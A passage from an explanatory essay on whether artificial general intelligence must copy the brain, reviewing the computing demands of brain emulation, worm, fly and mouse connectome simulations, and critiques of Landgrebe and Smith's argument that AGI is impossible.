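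The roadmap's more optimistic forecast was that $1 million would buy enough processing for a spiking model of a human brain by 2019. Its more cautious forecast, based on the prices of ordinary computers, was 2042. El Capitan cost about $600 million, so the 2019 forecast was much too early, at least for general-purpose supercomputers.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious problem than memory, but Zanichelli and colleagues find the reverse for mammal brains. They estimate that simulating each mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. One modern graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, can do the arithmetic for all 70 million neurons. But the model would fill the memory of four to seven GPUs, even with 288 gigabytes on each.

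With the same computation and memory per neuron, simulating a human brain would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. About 300 to 3,400 chips performing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each could do the arithmetic, but storing the model would take 4,500 to 9,000. A neuron's spike may also have to reach thousands of cells stored on other chips, and if the connections between chips are too slow, the processors sit idle until spikes arrive. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and communication are adequate, so a computer that reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s may still be unable to match a brain.

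Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes the largest brain simulation so far, which Fudan University in China ran in 2024 with 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. To make it run, the researchers cut the number of synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fraction of the real number. They also had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells. Faster chips would shorten the run time, but researchers would still need data on how the neurons are connected.

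## What simulations of worm, fly and mouse brains have reproduced

The Fudan researchers had to guess how the neurons of a human brain connect to one another, but for a worm and a fly, other researchers have traced those connections cell by cell. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* recounts a 2012 debate between the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon about the value of such maps, in which Seung argued that they could reveal how a brain computes. Most simulations built on these maps leave out nearly all the biology inside the cells. If the fidelity premise is right, these simulations should fail to do much of what the animals do.

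### The worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode about a millimetre long. The usual laboratory form has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a map of their wiring in 1986. The map had a major gap in the ventral cord, which runs along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, earlier attempts to complete the map assumed without justification that several well-traced neurons were typical of others.

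OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm, including its muscles and the physics of its body. Its volunteers have released software for modelling the neurons, along with a simulated body that wriggles through fluid. They have not yet simulated a worm that feeds, learns and avoids danger as real worms do. Much of the delay comes from missing measurements, because the wiring map does not show how strongly one neuron affects another or, in many cases, whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

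Later models reproduce particular behaviours. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues combined multi-compartment neurons with a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, and their simulated worm zigzagged towards an attractive target much as real worms do. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers only a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. Without stimulation, the network's forward neurons settled at a higher level of activity than its reversal neurons. An earlier study also found that the worm's network favours forward movement.

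*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) directly tested how well the worm's wiring predicts how signals travel between its neurons. The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time in the worm's head and recorded the others with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein glows more brightly when a cell is active. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured whether the first excited or inhibited the second, how strongly and how fast. The results differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy.

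Randi and colleagues confirmed with mutant worms that part of the difference came from extrasynaptic signals. A neuron releases these chemicals into the surrounding tissue, where they can reach cells it has no synapse with. Some of these signals acted in less than a second, so modellers can't treat them all as slow background changes. The measured effects also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did.

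So even for 302 neurons, the wiring diagram is not enough. Randi and colleagues improved on it by measuring how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron. These measurements describe whole cells and did not require tracking the molecules that carry the signals. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on anatomy alone, but it gives little support to the idea that a model must include everything inside the cell.

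### A whole fly brain made of simple neurons

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used an early version of this map to simulate more than 125,000 neurons in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

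Every neuron in the simulation is an integrate-and-fire unit with the same electrical properties. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

wᵢⱼ = c · sⱼ · nᵢⱼ

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses between them. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron j appears to release an excitatory chemical and −1 if it appears to release an inhibitory one. The constant c is the same for the whole brain. A connection with 20 synapses is therefore always exactly twice as strong as one with ten, which is unlikely to be true of a real fly.

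Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing and water-sensing neurons and noted which other neurons fired. The model accurately predicted which neurons respond to these tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also activated neurons in the model's feeding region to see which would make the feeding motor neurons fire. They then used light to activate the corresponding cells in living flies, and the flies' behaviour supported the predictions. The model also identified a small set of neurons that control antennal grooming, in which a fly cleans its antennae with its front legs.

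This is strong evidence that a crude model can capture some real pathways, because the researchers tested its predictions by intervening in living animals. But the predictions were mostly about whether a cell would fire or a fly would feed, and most cells in the brain don't trigger feeding. Always predicting "no" would be right much of the time, so the correct "yes" predictions are more informative.

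The simulated brain is also inactive until someone stimulates it, whereas a living brain is always active. The model does not learn, and it does not simulate hunger, so its response to sugar is the same whether the fly is meant to be hungry or full. It can reproduce a short pathway from taste to movement, but not the internal states that determine whether a fly responds to the taste.

### Fixed wiring, trained parameters

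The fly's visual system is a harder test, because detecting motion requires comparing light at different places and times. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types in the pathways that detect motion. They fixed the wiring according to the connectome, treated the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the synapses as unknown, and used gradient descent to find values that let the network detect motion in videos.

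The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but only 734 trained parameters, because cells of the same type share parameters. Lappalainen and colleagues did not fit the model to recordings of neurons, so they could use such recordings to test it. They found that it agreed with measurements from 26 studies, including the responses of the T4 and T5 cells, which fire most for motion in a preferred direction.

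Each neuron in the model has a voltage but produces no spikes, so the match did not depend on detailed biophysics. Researchers did need to know that this part of the brain detects motion, because they trained the network on that task. They have no comparable task for most of a fly's central brain, let alone for the parts of a human brain that plan and reason. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the network is a template of the fly's visual system and does not describe how one particular fly's brain works.

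### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walks, cleans itself and eats beside a display of flickering neurons. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes the more modest claim that the company combined existing models of the fly's brain, visual system and body.

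Virtual sugar on a leg activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust on the antennae activates touch neurons. The program then runs Shiu's brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Of these, DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and others start grooming. Feeding depends on a motor neuron, MN9.

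Eon uses software controllers in place of the roughly 15,000 neurons of the nerve cord to turn each command into joint movements. The walking controller had learned to imitate the gait of real flies before Eon connected it to the brain model. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

The company acknowledges most of the limitations. A fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon uses only a few, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Lappalainen's model supplies the visual activity, but Eon calls this activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does. The company also warns that 15 milliseconds may be too long for some behaviours. A fruit fly beats its wings about three times in that time. Eon does not claim to have proved that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

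Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movement from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to model a fly, but it means that the simulated brain does not produce the most lifelike part of the video, the coordinated movement of six legs.

Carboncopies, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that such a body can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the brain sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the walking controller still produces a normal step. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible action at any moment. A program with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if touching sugar, otherwise walk towards the food) could produce much the same video.

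In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, says any random network connected to this body might generate a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, accepts in the same article that the company has not made a full copy of a fly and suggests calling the result an "embodied model". Shiu's original model had already simulated the neural responses for feeding and grooming without a body, and adding a body provides little new evidence that the brain model is right.

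### A worm's brain in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that realistic movement reveals little about the brain model behind it. The researchers connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. The fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons of any kind.

The fly body has 148 sensors that report the positions and movements of its joints. Brunton and colleagues sent these signals in random combinations to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, ignoring whether each neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else. They left the worm's synapses untrained and trained a separate artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts itself to obtain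 more reward, and rewarded the network for matching the recorded movements of real flies.

The model walked very realistically, even though its brain came from a worm, which has no legs. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we learn nothing about either animal from the model. They argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the artificial network between the brain and the legs.

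*The digital sphinx* did not test this claim, which is the main complaint in the public reviews that the journal eLife published with it in August 2026. One reviewer asked for the worm's connections to be shuffled, or replaced with a random network, to see whether the fly still walked. Another pointed out that real worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might contain circuits that help produce the rhythm of walking. If so, shuffling the connections would make the fly walk worse.

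The worm's brain may not have produced the rhythm. Brunton and colleagues note that its neurons were active in cycles because signals from the stepping legs drove them in cycles, so it may only have passed the body's rhythm on to the trained network. Sending those signals straight to the trained network would show whether the worm's brain contributed anything.

A third reviewer doubted that the model was scientifically meaningless and suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviours that aren't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the researchers would have recognised a bad model if they had not made it absurd on purpose. Anyone who connects a simulated fly brain to a simulated fly body faces this problem, because a wrong model there looks sensible.

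### Shuffling the connections

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) ran a shuffled-wiring test on the fly visual network, using the task of identifying the direction of a moving edge. When the network with the real wiring and one with random connections both started from fresh parameter values, their errors differed by only 0.002. The difference was much larger when both started from values already trained on the real wiring. In that case, after five training steps, the error was 0.51 with the real wiring and 0.70 with random connections.

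Dhiman also tried a stricter comparison, in which connections swapped targets but every neuron kept the same number of inputs and outputs. The error was again almost the same as with the real wiring. The random networks in the first comparison had been more active than the real network, but this difference disappeared in the stricter comparison.

This shows how easily a flawed comparison can make a connectome seem useful, but it doesn't show that wiring is unimportant. The 250,000 swaps used to shuffle each network could have moved at most a third of its connections. Training also stopped after ten steps, with errors still close to 0.5. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual in such software, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5. The networks may have learned almost nothing by the time Dhiman compared them, and if so, even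 very useful wiring would have had no chance to help.

### The male fly connectome and video games

Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. They counted 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types in their 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, give a total of 125 million synaptic connections and call the map the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

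The nerve cord matters most for simulation because it contains the circuits that Eon replaced with software controllers. In 2025 Sarah Pugliese and colleagues, including some of the researchers who worked on the digital sphinx, used connectome simulations to identify a circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking. If a virtual fly walked using such circuits, without a controller that could already produce walking, that would be much better evidence that the wiring produces the behaviour.

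Within days of the map's release, programmers had connected it to video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes the software engineer Alex Wormuth's project to train the simulated fly brain to play the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program translates the resulting neural activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, used the connectome to control Mario in *Super Mario 64*, and the character jumps around and repeatedly bumps into walls.

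Such demonstrations show that one person can load a complete insect nervous system into a computer and run it. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, claims that they also validate the map's usefulness, because they show a biological brain processing arbitrary input and making functional decisions. But the programmer chooses which neurons receive input from the game and which ones control the buttons, and a fly has no neurons for either task. The map also contains no rule for how synapses change after a reward or punishment, so the programmer has to supply any learning rule.

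Almost any active network connected to a game's buttons will press them. To show that the fly's wiring helps, Wormuth would have to compare how long the fly network and a shuffled network survive in *Doom*, and Gizmodo's article mentions no such comparison. Even if the real wiring clearly did better, that would only show that it is useful for *Doom*, not that the simulation is faithful to the fly.

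### The mouse

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, was the most ambitious attempt to simulate a mammal's brain in biological detail. Its goal was to simulate a mouse brain, and eventually a human one. In 2009 Markram said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

In 2015 the project published a model of rat cortex, and Nolte and colleagues later used a version of it to study chaos. The researchers had no complete wiring map, so they used the shapes of the cells to work out where synapses should form. The model reproduced several findings from experiments on tissue and living animals, although the researchers had not tuned it to do so. For example, it could switch between synchronised and irregular activity, as real cortex does. The project later extended its cortical model to 4.2 million neurons, but ended in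 December 2024 without producing a detailed simulation of a whole mouse brain.

One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failed project whose history should be a lesson to people who want to add more detail. The project did fall short of Markram's promise, but the criticism is too harsh on its models, which made experiments such as Nolte's restarts possible. Still, Blue Brain simulated cortical tissue and never produced a virtual animal that could act on what it sensed.

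In November 2025 the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, announced a much larger simulation on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It covers the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The simulation divides each neuron into many compartments and tracks ion flows and voltages in its branches. It uses databases of cell types and of connections between brain regions, which do not specify the synapses between individual neurons.

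Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each with 48 cores for computation. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) reports that the project included a run on the full machine, so each core handled only slightly more than one neuron. By contrast, Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a single modern graphics processor can run a simple model of an insect's entire nervous system.

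Detailed models can be very slow. *Enhanced beta power emerges from simulated parkinsonian primary motor cortex* describes a separate simulation of 10,073 neurons in the mouse's motor cortex, in which some of the largest cells had more than 700 compartments. One second of activity took about two hours to compute on a 64-node supercomputer, or about 7,200 times slower than real time. At that speed, simulating a mouse learning a task over ten minutes of practice would take about 50 days. The researchers were still able to run more than 100,000 simulations to develop and study the model, but simulating long periods of learning is impractical.

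The motor cortex model matches recordings from mice at rest and during movement, and it can show how Parkinson's disease might strengthen the brain's beta rhythm. The Fugaku team hopes to study epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease in a similar way. It demonstrated its simulated cortex at rest, without a body to control or a problem to solve. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of the project, said that "God is in the details", but called the simulation a technical feat and only a first step.

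*Embodied bidirectional simulation of a spiking cortico-basal ganglia-cerebellar-thalamic brain model* connects a simpler model of several mouse brain regions, also running on Fugaku, to a mouse's body. The researchers tested whether motor commands from the brain model could make the mouse push and pull a lever. They assumed in advance what certain neurons in the motor cortex represented, so this first test checked whether the brain and body worked together more than it tested anything the mouse had learned.

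### Whether more detail has brought more function

So far, more biological detail has not produced more capable simulated animals. The largest detailed simulation was shown at rest, while much simpler models of a fly's brain can trigger feeding or detect motion. Zhao's worm model is a partial exception, since it has multi-compartment neurons and moves towards a target, but nobody has shown that it needs those compartments to do so.

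A defender of the fidelity premise could reasonably call the comparison unfair, because a mouse brain is vastly larger than a fly's and researchers know much less about its wiring. The detailed mouse models may do little because their connections are wrong rather than because detail is useless. Existing results can't settle that, although the small-animal experiments that Zanichelli and colleagues propose might. Existing results do show that extra detail inside the neurons does not make up for missing information about how the neurons affect one another.

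A second problem is that correct behaviour does not show that a brain model is right. The 2008 roadmap's strict definition of emulation is meant to exclude outputs that match only because of how the output function is defined. In the digital sphinx, that function is the trained network connecting the worm's neurons to the fly's legs, which can make the legs move correctly even though the neurons belong to the wrong animal.

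Researchers therefore need to test what happens inside the model. Carboncopies proposes checking whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as those of a living fly, including when the fly is not performing a task. A more demanding test is to silence or activate a neuron in both the model and the animal and see whether the effects match. Shiu and colleagues did something like this for feeding, which makes their model more convincing than Eon's video, even though the model had no body.

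Such tests are difficult because no method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu and one of the Fugaku project's leaders, also report that researchers rarely have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal. Januszewski and Jain describe a preliminary dataset that combines the two for a young zebrafish. With such data, researchers could fit a model to some of an animal's activity and test it on the rest, without combining measurements from different animals.

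An AGI would not have to pass any of these tests, because it is defined by its performance. The digital sphinx is a warning for anyone who wants to emulate a worm or a fly, but it is also a counterexample to the idea that realistic behaviour requires a realistic brain. It is only a small counterexample, because imitating a recorded walk is far easier than reasoning about an unfamiliar problem.

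## Whether a machine must copy the brain to be intelligent

If an AGI only has to perform as well as a person, it is not obvious why it must work like a brain. The copying premise is that it must. Its most explicit defenders are Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In the foreword to their book, which reached a second edition in 2025, they argue roughly as follows.

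1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Such an emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of that kind for a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

They conclude that AGI is impossible, and they extend this to animals: no machine will ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow.

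Step 2 is the copying premise. Steps 3 and 4 describe an obstacle that faster computers would not remove. A computer can run only the models that people give it or that it derives from data, and Landgrebe and Smith think neither source can supply an adequate model of a brain.

### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", such as clocks, whose behaviour can be captured by explicit equations. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven properties the book uses to identify a complex system and suggests that computer systems can have similar properties.

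| Property | Meaning | Possible counterpart in a computer, according to Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary change | The system gains and loses elements, and the kinds of element and interaction can change | A network's weights change during training |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of element interact in different ways, as proteins do in a cell | Different kinds of layer in a network do different jobs |
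| Force overlay | The fundamental forces of physics act together | Arguably, the interactions inside a simulated world |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over the system's possible states does not predict its path | Training can get stuck at one solution and never reach others |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | Arguably, the activity inside a simulated world |
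| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its environment keeps changing | Attention, a mechanism that lets language models take account of surrounding text |
| Chaos | Small differences in the starting state can grow large | Training can be chaotic or nearly so |

Some of these matches are loose. Attention, for example, helps a model use context but does not change the boundary between the model and its environment. Simon's more important objection is that an AGI may not need these properties, because it has to match human intelligence, not human complexity. He also doubts that the brain has all seven, since researchers still disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

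### Non-ergodicity and learning from the past

Landgrebe and Smith rest the formal part of their case on non-ergodicity. A process X(t) is ergodic if its average over a long time in a single run equals its average across all possible runs:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) borrows a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the median player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, while a few players with enormous winnings raise the average to about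 $13,000.

Machine learning relies on a similar average. Developers minimise a network's average loss on training examples and expect a low loss on future ones. Statistical theory supports this expectation if both sets of examples come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds when people are involved, because human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing. A conversation can always take a turn that no earlier conversation took, so no collection of past conversations is an adequate sample.

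This is a real difficulty, and learned weather models have a version of it. They do worse when heat or wind breaks records, but their forecasts are still of some use. A model may therefore still work in new conditions, even without a guarantee that it will.

Non-ergodicity does not by itself prevent modelling. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet one can calculate a player's chance of having a given sum after 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that the example is too regular to represent real complex systems. Their other example is a bottle of water, whose particles behave ergodically when the water is at rest and non-ergodically when it is heated or shaken. But engineers routinely model heated and shaken water. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, such as the absence of any recurring patterns that a model could use, but human conversation has many such patterns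 despite its novelty.

Landgrebe and Smith also define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to such novelty without preparation, and believe human brains have it. As materialists, they accept that a physical process produces this ability. They still have to show that engineers could never build another process that produces it.

### Mathematically impossible or not yet known

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish between what is impossible with current technology, what is impossible under the laws of physics, and what is mathematically impossible. They mainly claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. One of their examples of this kind of impossibility is the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop when run on that input. He assumed that such a program exists and derived a contradiction.

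Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book contains no comparable proof about complex systems. He distinguishes the claim that no known method can model them from the claim that no method ever could. The book's evidence supports the first claim, but its conclusion requires the second. He points to wording such as "any known type of mathematical model" and "any existing form of mathematics", which leaves room for new methods. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg in support of the second claim, but their opinion is not a proof. Rapaport also quotes the complex systems textbook that the book relies on most, which rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them algorithmic.

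Landgrebe and Smith's comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine is misleading, because a perpetual motion machine would violate well-tested laws of physics, and nobody has identified a law that an AGI would violate. Walid Saba (2022), an AI researcher whose review of their book is mostly favourable, also thinks "never" is too strong, since mathematicians may yet discover the mathematics that mental processes require.

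Rapaport's other main objection is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection from machines. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Rapaport would compare the total number of serious accidents instead. Landgrebe and Smith also expect machines with inadequate models of language to miss puns and respond badly to cries for help, but people sometimes do both. An AGI would only have to fall within the range of human ability. Leaving things out may even be necessary, because anyone who tried to consider every detail of the world would be too overwhelmed to act.

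Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they ask for "adequate" models, which Simon takes to mean models accurate enough for the task. That standard is more reasonable, but it makes step 4 an empirical question. Whether a model is accurate enough to drive a car or hold a conversation depends on how well it performs, which complexity does not settle in advance.

### Universal approximation and the laws of physics

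In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical arguments for AGI, as well as disputing the evidence from benchmark scores. One argument starts from the universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians proved in the late 1980s. The theorems concern a network with a single layer of units between input and output, which computes

g(x) = C · φ(Ax + b)

Here A, b and C contain the network's weights and constants, and φ is the nonlinear function that each unit applies. If φ is continuous and not a polynomial, a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a closed, bounded range of inputs. Some people infer from this that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can produce it.

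Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They are right, and this is enough to defeat the inference. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can also match any continuous function over a bounded range, and nobody concludes from this that polynomials will become intelligent.

They add that the theorem covers a fixed function on a limited range of inputs, whereas real environments are open, and complex systems may have no stable function to learn. The point about stability is weaker. A person may answer the same question differently on two days, but a fixed rule can produce both answers if it also takes her current state, including her memories, as input.

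The other argument comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis states that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a broader principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer could in theory simulate a brain.

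Landgrebe and Smith reply, fairly, that the principle is a conjecture. They also point out that a simulation needs the right equations and starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the environment that exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody could measure all this, but that is an obstacle only if a simulation must model individual particles, and the evidence from smaller nervous systems gives little reason to think so.

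The second reply also weakens their thesis. They now say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known, only that nobody can obtain the necessary models and measurements. But the book says that a mathematical impossibility does not depend on shortcomings in the data, and a starting state that nobody can measure is such a shortcoming. This supports Rapaport's diagnosis that they have shown at most a limit on current knowledge, though they still conclude that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

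Their last reply is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. That is true, but it is also true of the person whose brain is simulated. Given suitable inputs, an exact simulation of a competent person's brain should solve problems about as well as she does, which is all their definition of AGI requires.

### Building a mind without predicting one

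Steps 2 and 3 of the argument depend on what "emulate" means. If it means matching human abilities, step 2 is true by definition, but step 3 doesn't follow, because a machine can match a person's abilities without predicting what she will do. If it means reproducing the brain's internal processes, step 3 is plausible, but step 2 needs a defence.

Simon makes a similar distinction with hurricanes. Meteorologists cannot predict exactly where and when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. In the same way, an AGI does not have to match any particular brain.

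Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an AGI would need adequate models of complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, because people cope with these systems and an AGI would have to as well. This argument does not depend on copying a brain. Simon replies that people do not cope with hurricanes or market crashes very well, and that computer models are among the best tools they have for it. Imperfect models are enough to cope as well as people actually do, and people could not meet a higher standard either. He also notes that although there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity, approximation was good enough for NASA's DART spacecraft to hit an asteroid about 160 metres across in 2022.

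People can also build systems that they cannot model. Saba credits this point to the AI pioneer John McCarthy and gives the example of a program that rewrites itself as it runs. An ordinary computer can run such programs, but no general method can predict what every one of them will do. Engineers built working steam engines for a century before anyone developed a theory of heat engines, and evolution produced brains without a model.

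Landgrebe and Smith could correctly reply that a program, unlike a steam engine, is itself a piece of mathematics, but it does not have to be a mathematical model of a brain. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good, and the developers do not need to know how a person, or even the finished network, solves the problem. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous reviewer suggests that the book's argument may therefore be more relevant to safety than to feasibility. If people can build complex systems that they do not understand, they may be able to build an AGI but unable to prove that it is safe.

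### Multiple realisability and flight

Philosophers have a general reason to doubt the copying premise, called multiple realisability, which is the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state or ability. In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that if pain were a particular physical state of a mammal's brain, an octopus could feel pain only if its very different brain could be in that same state. He thought it more plausible that pain is a functional state. According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and what it does. For example, someone's memory of where they left their keys comes from having put them there, and it leads them to look in the right drawer. On this view, anything that plays that role is a memory of that kind, whatever it is made of.

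Crows provide some evidence for multiple realisability. They lack the six-layered cortex of mammals but rival apes on several tests of reasoning and planning, so intelligence does not depend on the mammalian layout. However, crows still have neurons and synapses much like ours, so they do not show that something without neurons could be intelligent.

Artificial networks are a better test of the copying premise. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that current AI systems use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation, learn from far more data than any person encounters, and fail in ways that people do not. These differences make them poor copies of a brain, so whatever general abilities they have count against the premise. GPT-5's partial success on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is evidence that a machine can get a good part of the way to AGI without copying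 a brain, though not that it can get the whole way.

Some well-known objections to functionalism concern consciousness, not intelligence. In 1978 Ned Block imagined the people of China using radios to play the roles of neurons in a single brain. Many people find it hard to believe that the nation as a whole would feel pain. If the arrangement worked, it could still answer questions correctly, which is all the performance-based definition of AGI requires.

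Flight is the usual analogy for intelligence without a brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that we still don't understand feathers but can fly. Aircraft and birds stay up for the same reason, which a single formula describes:

L = ½ρv²SC

L is the lift, ρ the density of the air, v the speed and S the area of the wing. C is a number that depends mainly on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The formula applies to both a gliding gull and an airliner, and has no term for feathers. Copying birds still helped Wilbur Wright, who worked out how to keep an aircraft balanced after watching birds twist their wingtips.

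The analogy has two main weaknesses. First, engineers know which quantities produce lift, but nobody has a comparable formula for intelligence, so nobody can say which features of a brain are essential to it and which are incidental. Second, flight is only one of the things a bird does. An airliner cannot land on a twig, find its own food or heal a broken wing. Someone who thinks a machine must copy the brain can argue that general intelligence is more like doing everything a bird does than like flying, and that only something very like a bird could do all that.

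### Whether a brain is easier to replace than a brain cell

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson weighs two ways to build human-level AI. Engineers can look for algorithms that do most of the useful things a whole brain does, or they can emulate a brain, which requires a scan of it and a model of each type of brain cell. The model needs to reproduce only how a cell handles signals, not how it feeds or repairs itself.

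The simplest adequate substitute for a brain could be simpler than the simplest adequate substitute for one of its cells, even though a brain itself cannot be simpler than a cell. For this to be true, brains would have to be far more complicated than intelligence requires, and brain cells would have to be hard to simplify. Evolution might have produced an intelligent design that depends on complicated cells, and then been unable to simplify the cells without destroying the intelligence. In that case, faithful copying would be the harder way to build an AGI.

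Hanson raises the possibility that reproducing intelligence requires high-fidelity simulation of emergent behaviour, but he thinks it unlikely. The cells that first process sights and sounds seem to do fairly simple things for the brain, and he expects the same of most other brain cells. He also doubts that intelligence has a simple core. Each human task might have a simple solution, but a system that performs all of them might have to be complicated.

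So far, conventional AI has advanced much further than brain emulation, which has not reproduced everything a worm does. This is some evidence against Hanson's bet, but it is not strong, because companies have spent vastly more on conventional AI. Even if he is right, the copying premise does not follow, because he compares the difficulty of two routes to the same goal, while the premise is that only copying the brain can work.

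### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger (2023) raises a more radical objection in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that general intelligence depends on a kind of organisation that living things have and algorithms only imitate.

Jaeger's central example is a single cell. Its metabolism makes proteins and the fatty molecules of its membranes. The proteins fold properly only in carefully regulated fluid, which the membranes and transport proteins maintain by controlling what enters and leaves the cell. Each process depends on the others, so the cell continually makes itself, which biologists call autopoiesis. He thinks this gives even a bacterium a goal of its own, to stay alive, whereas a program's goals always come from somebody else.

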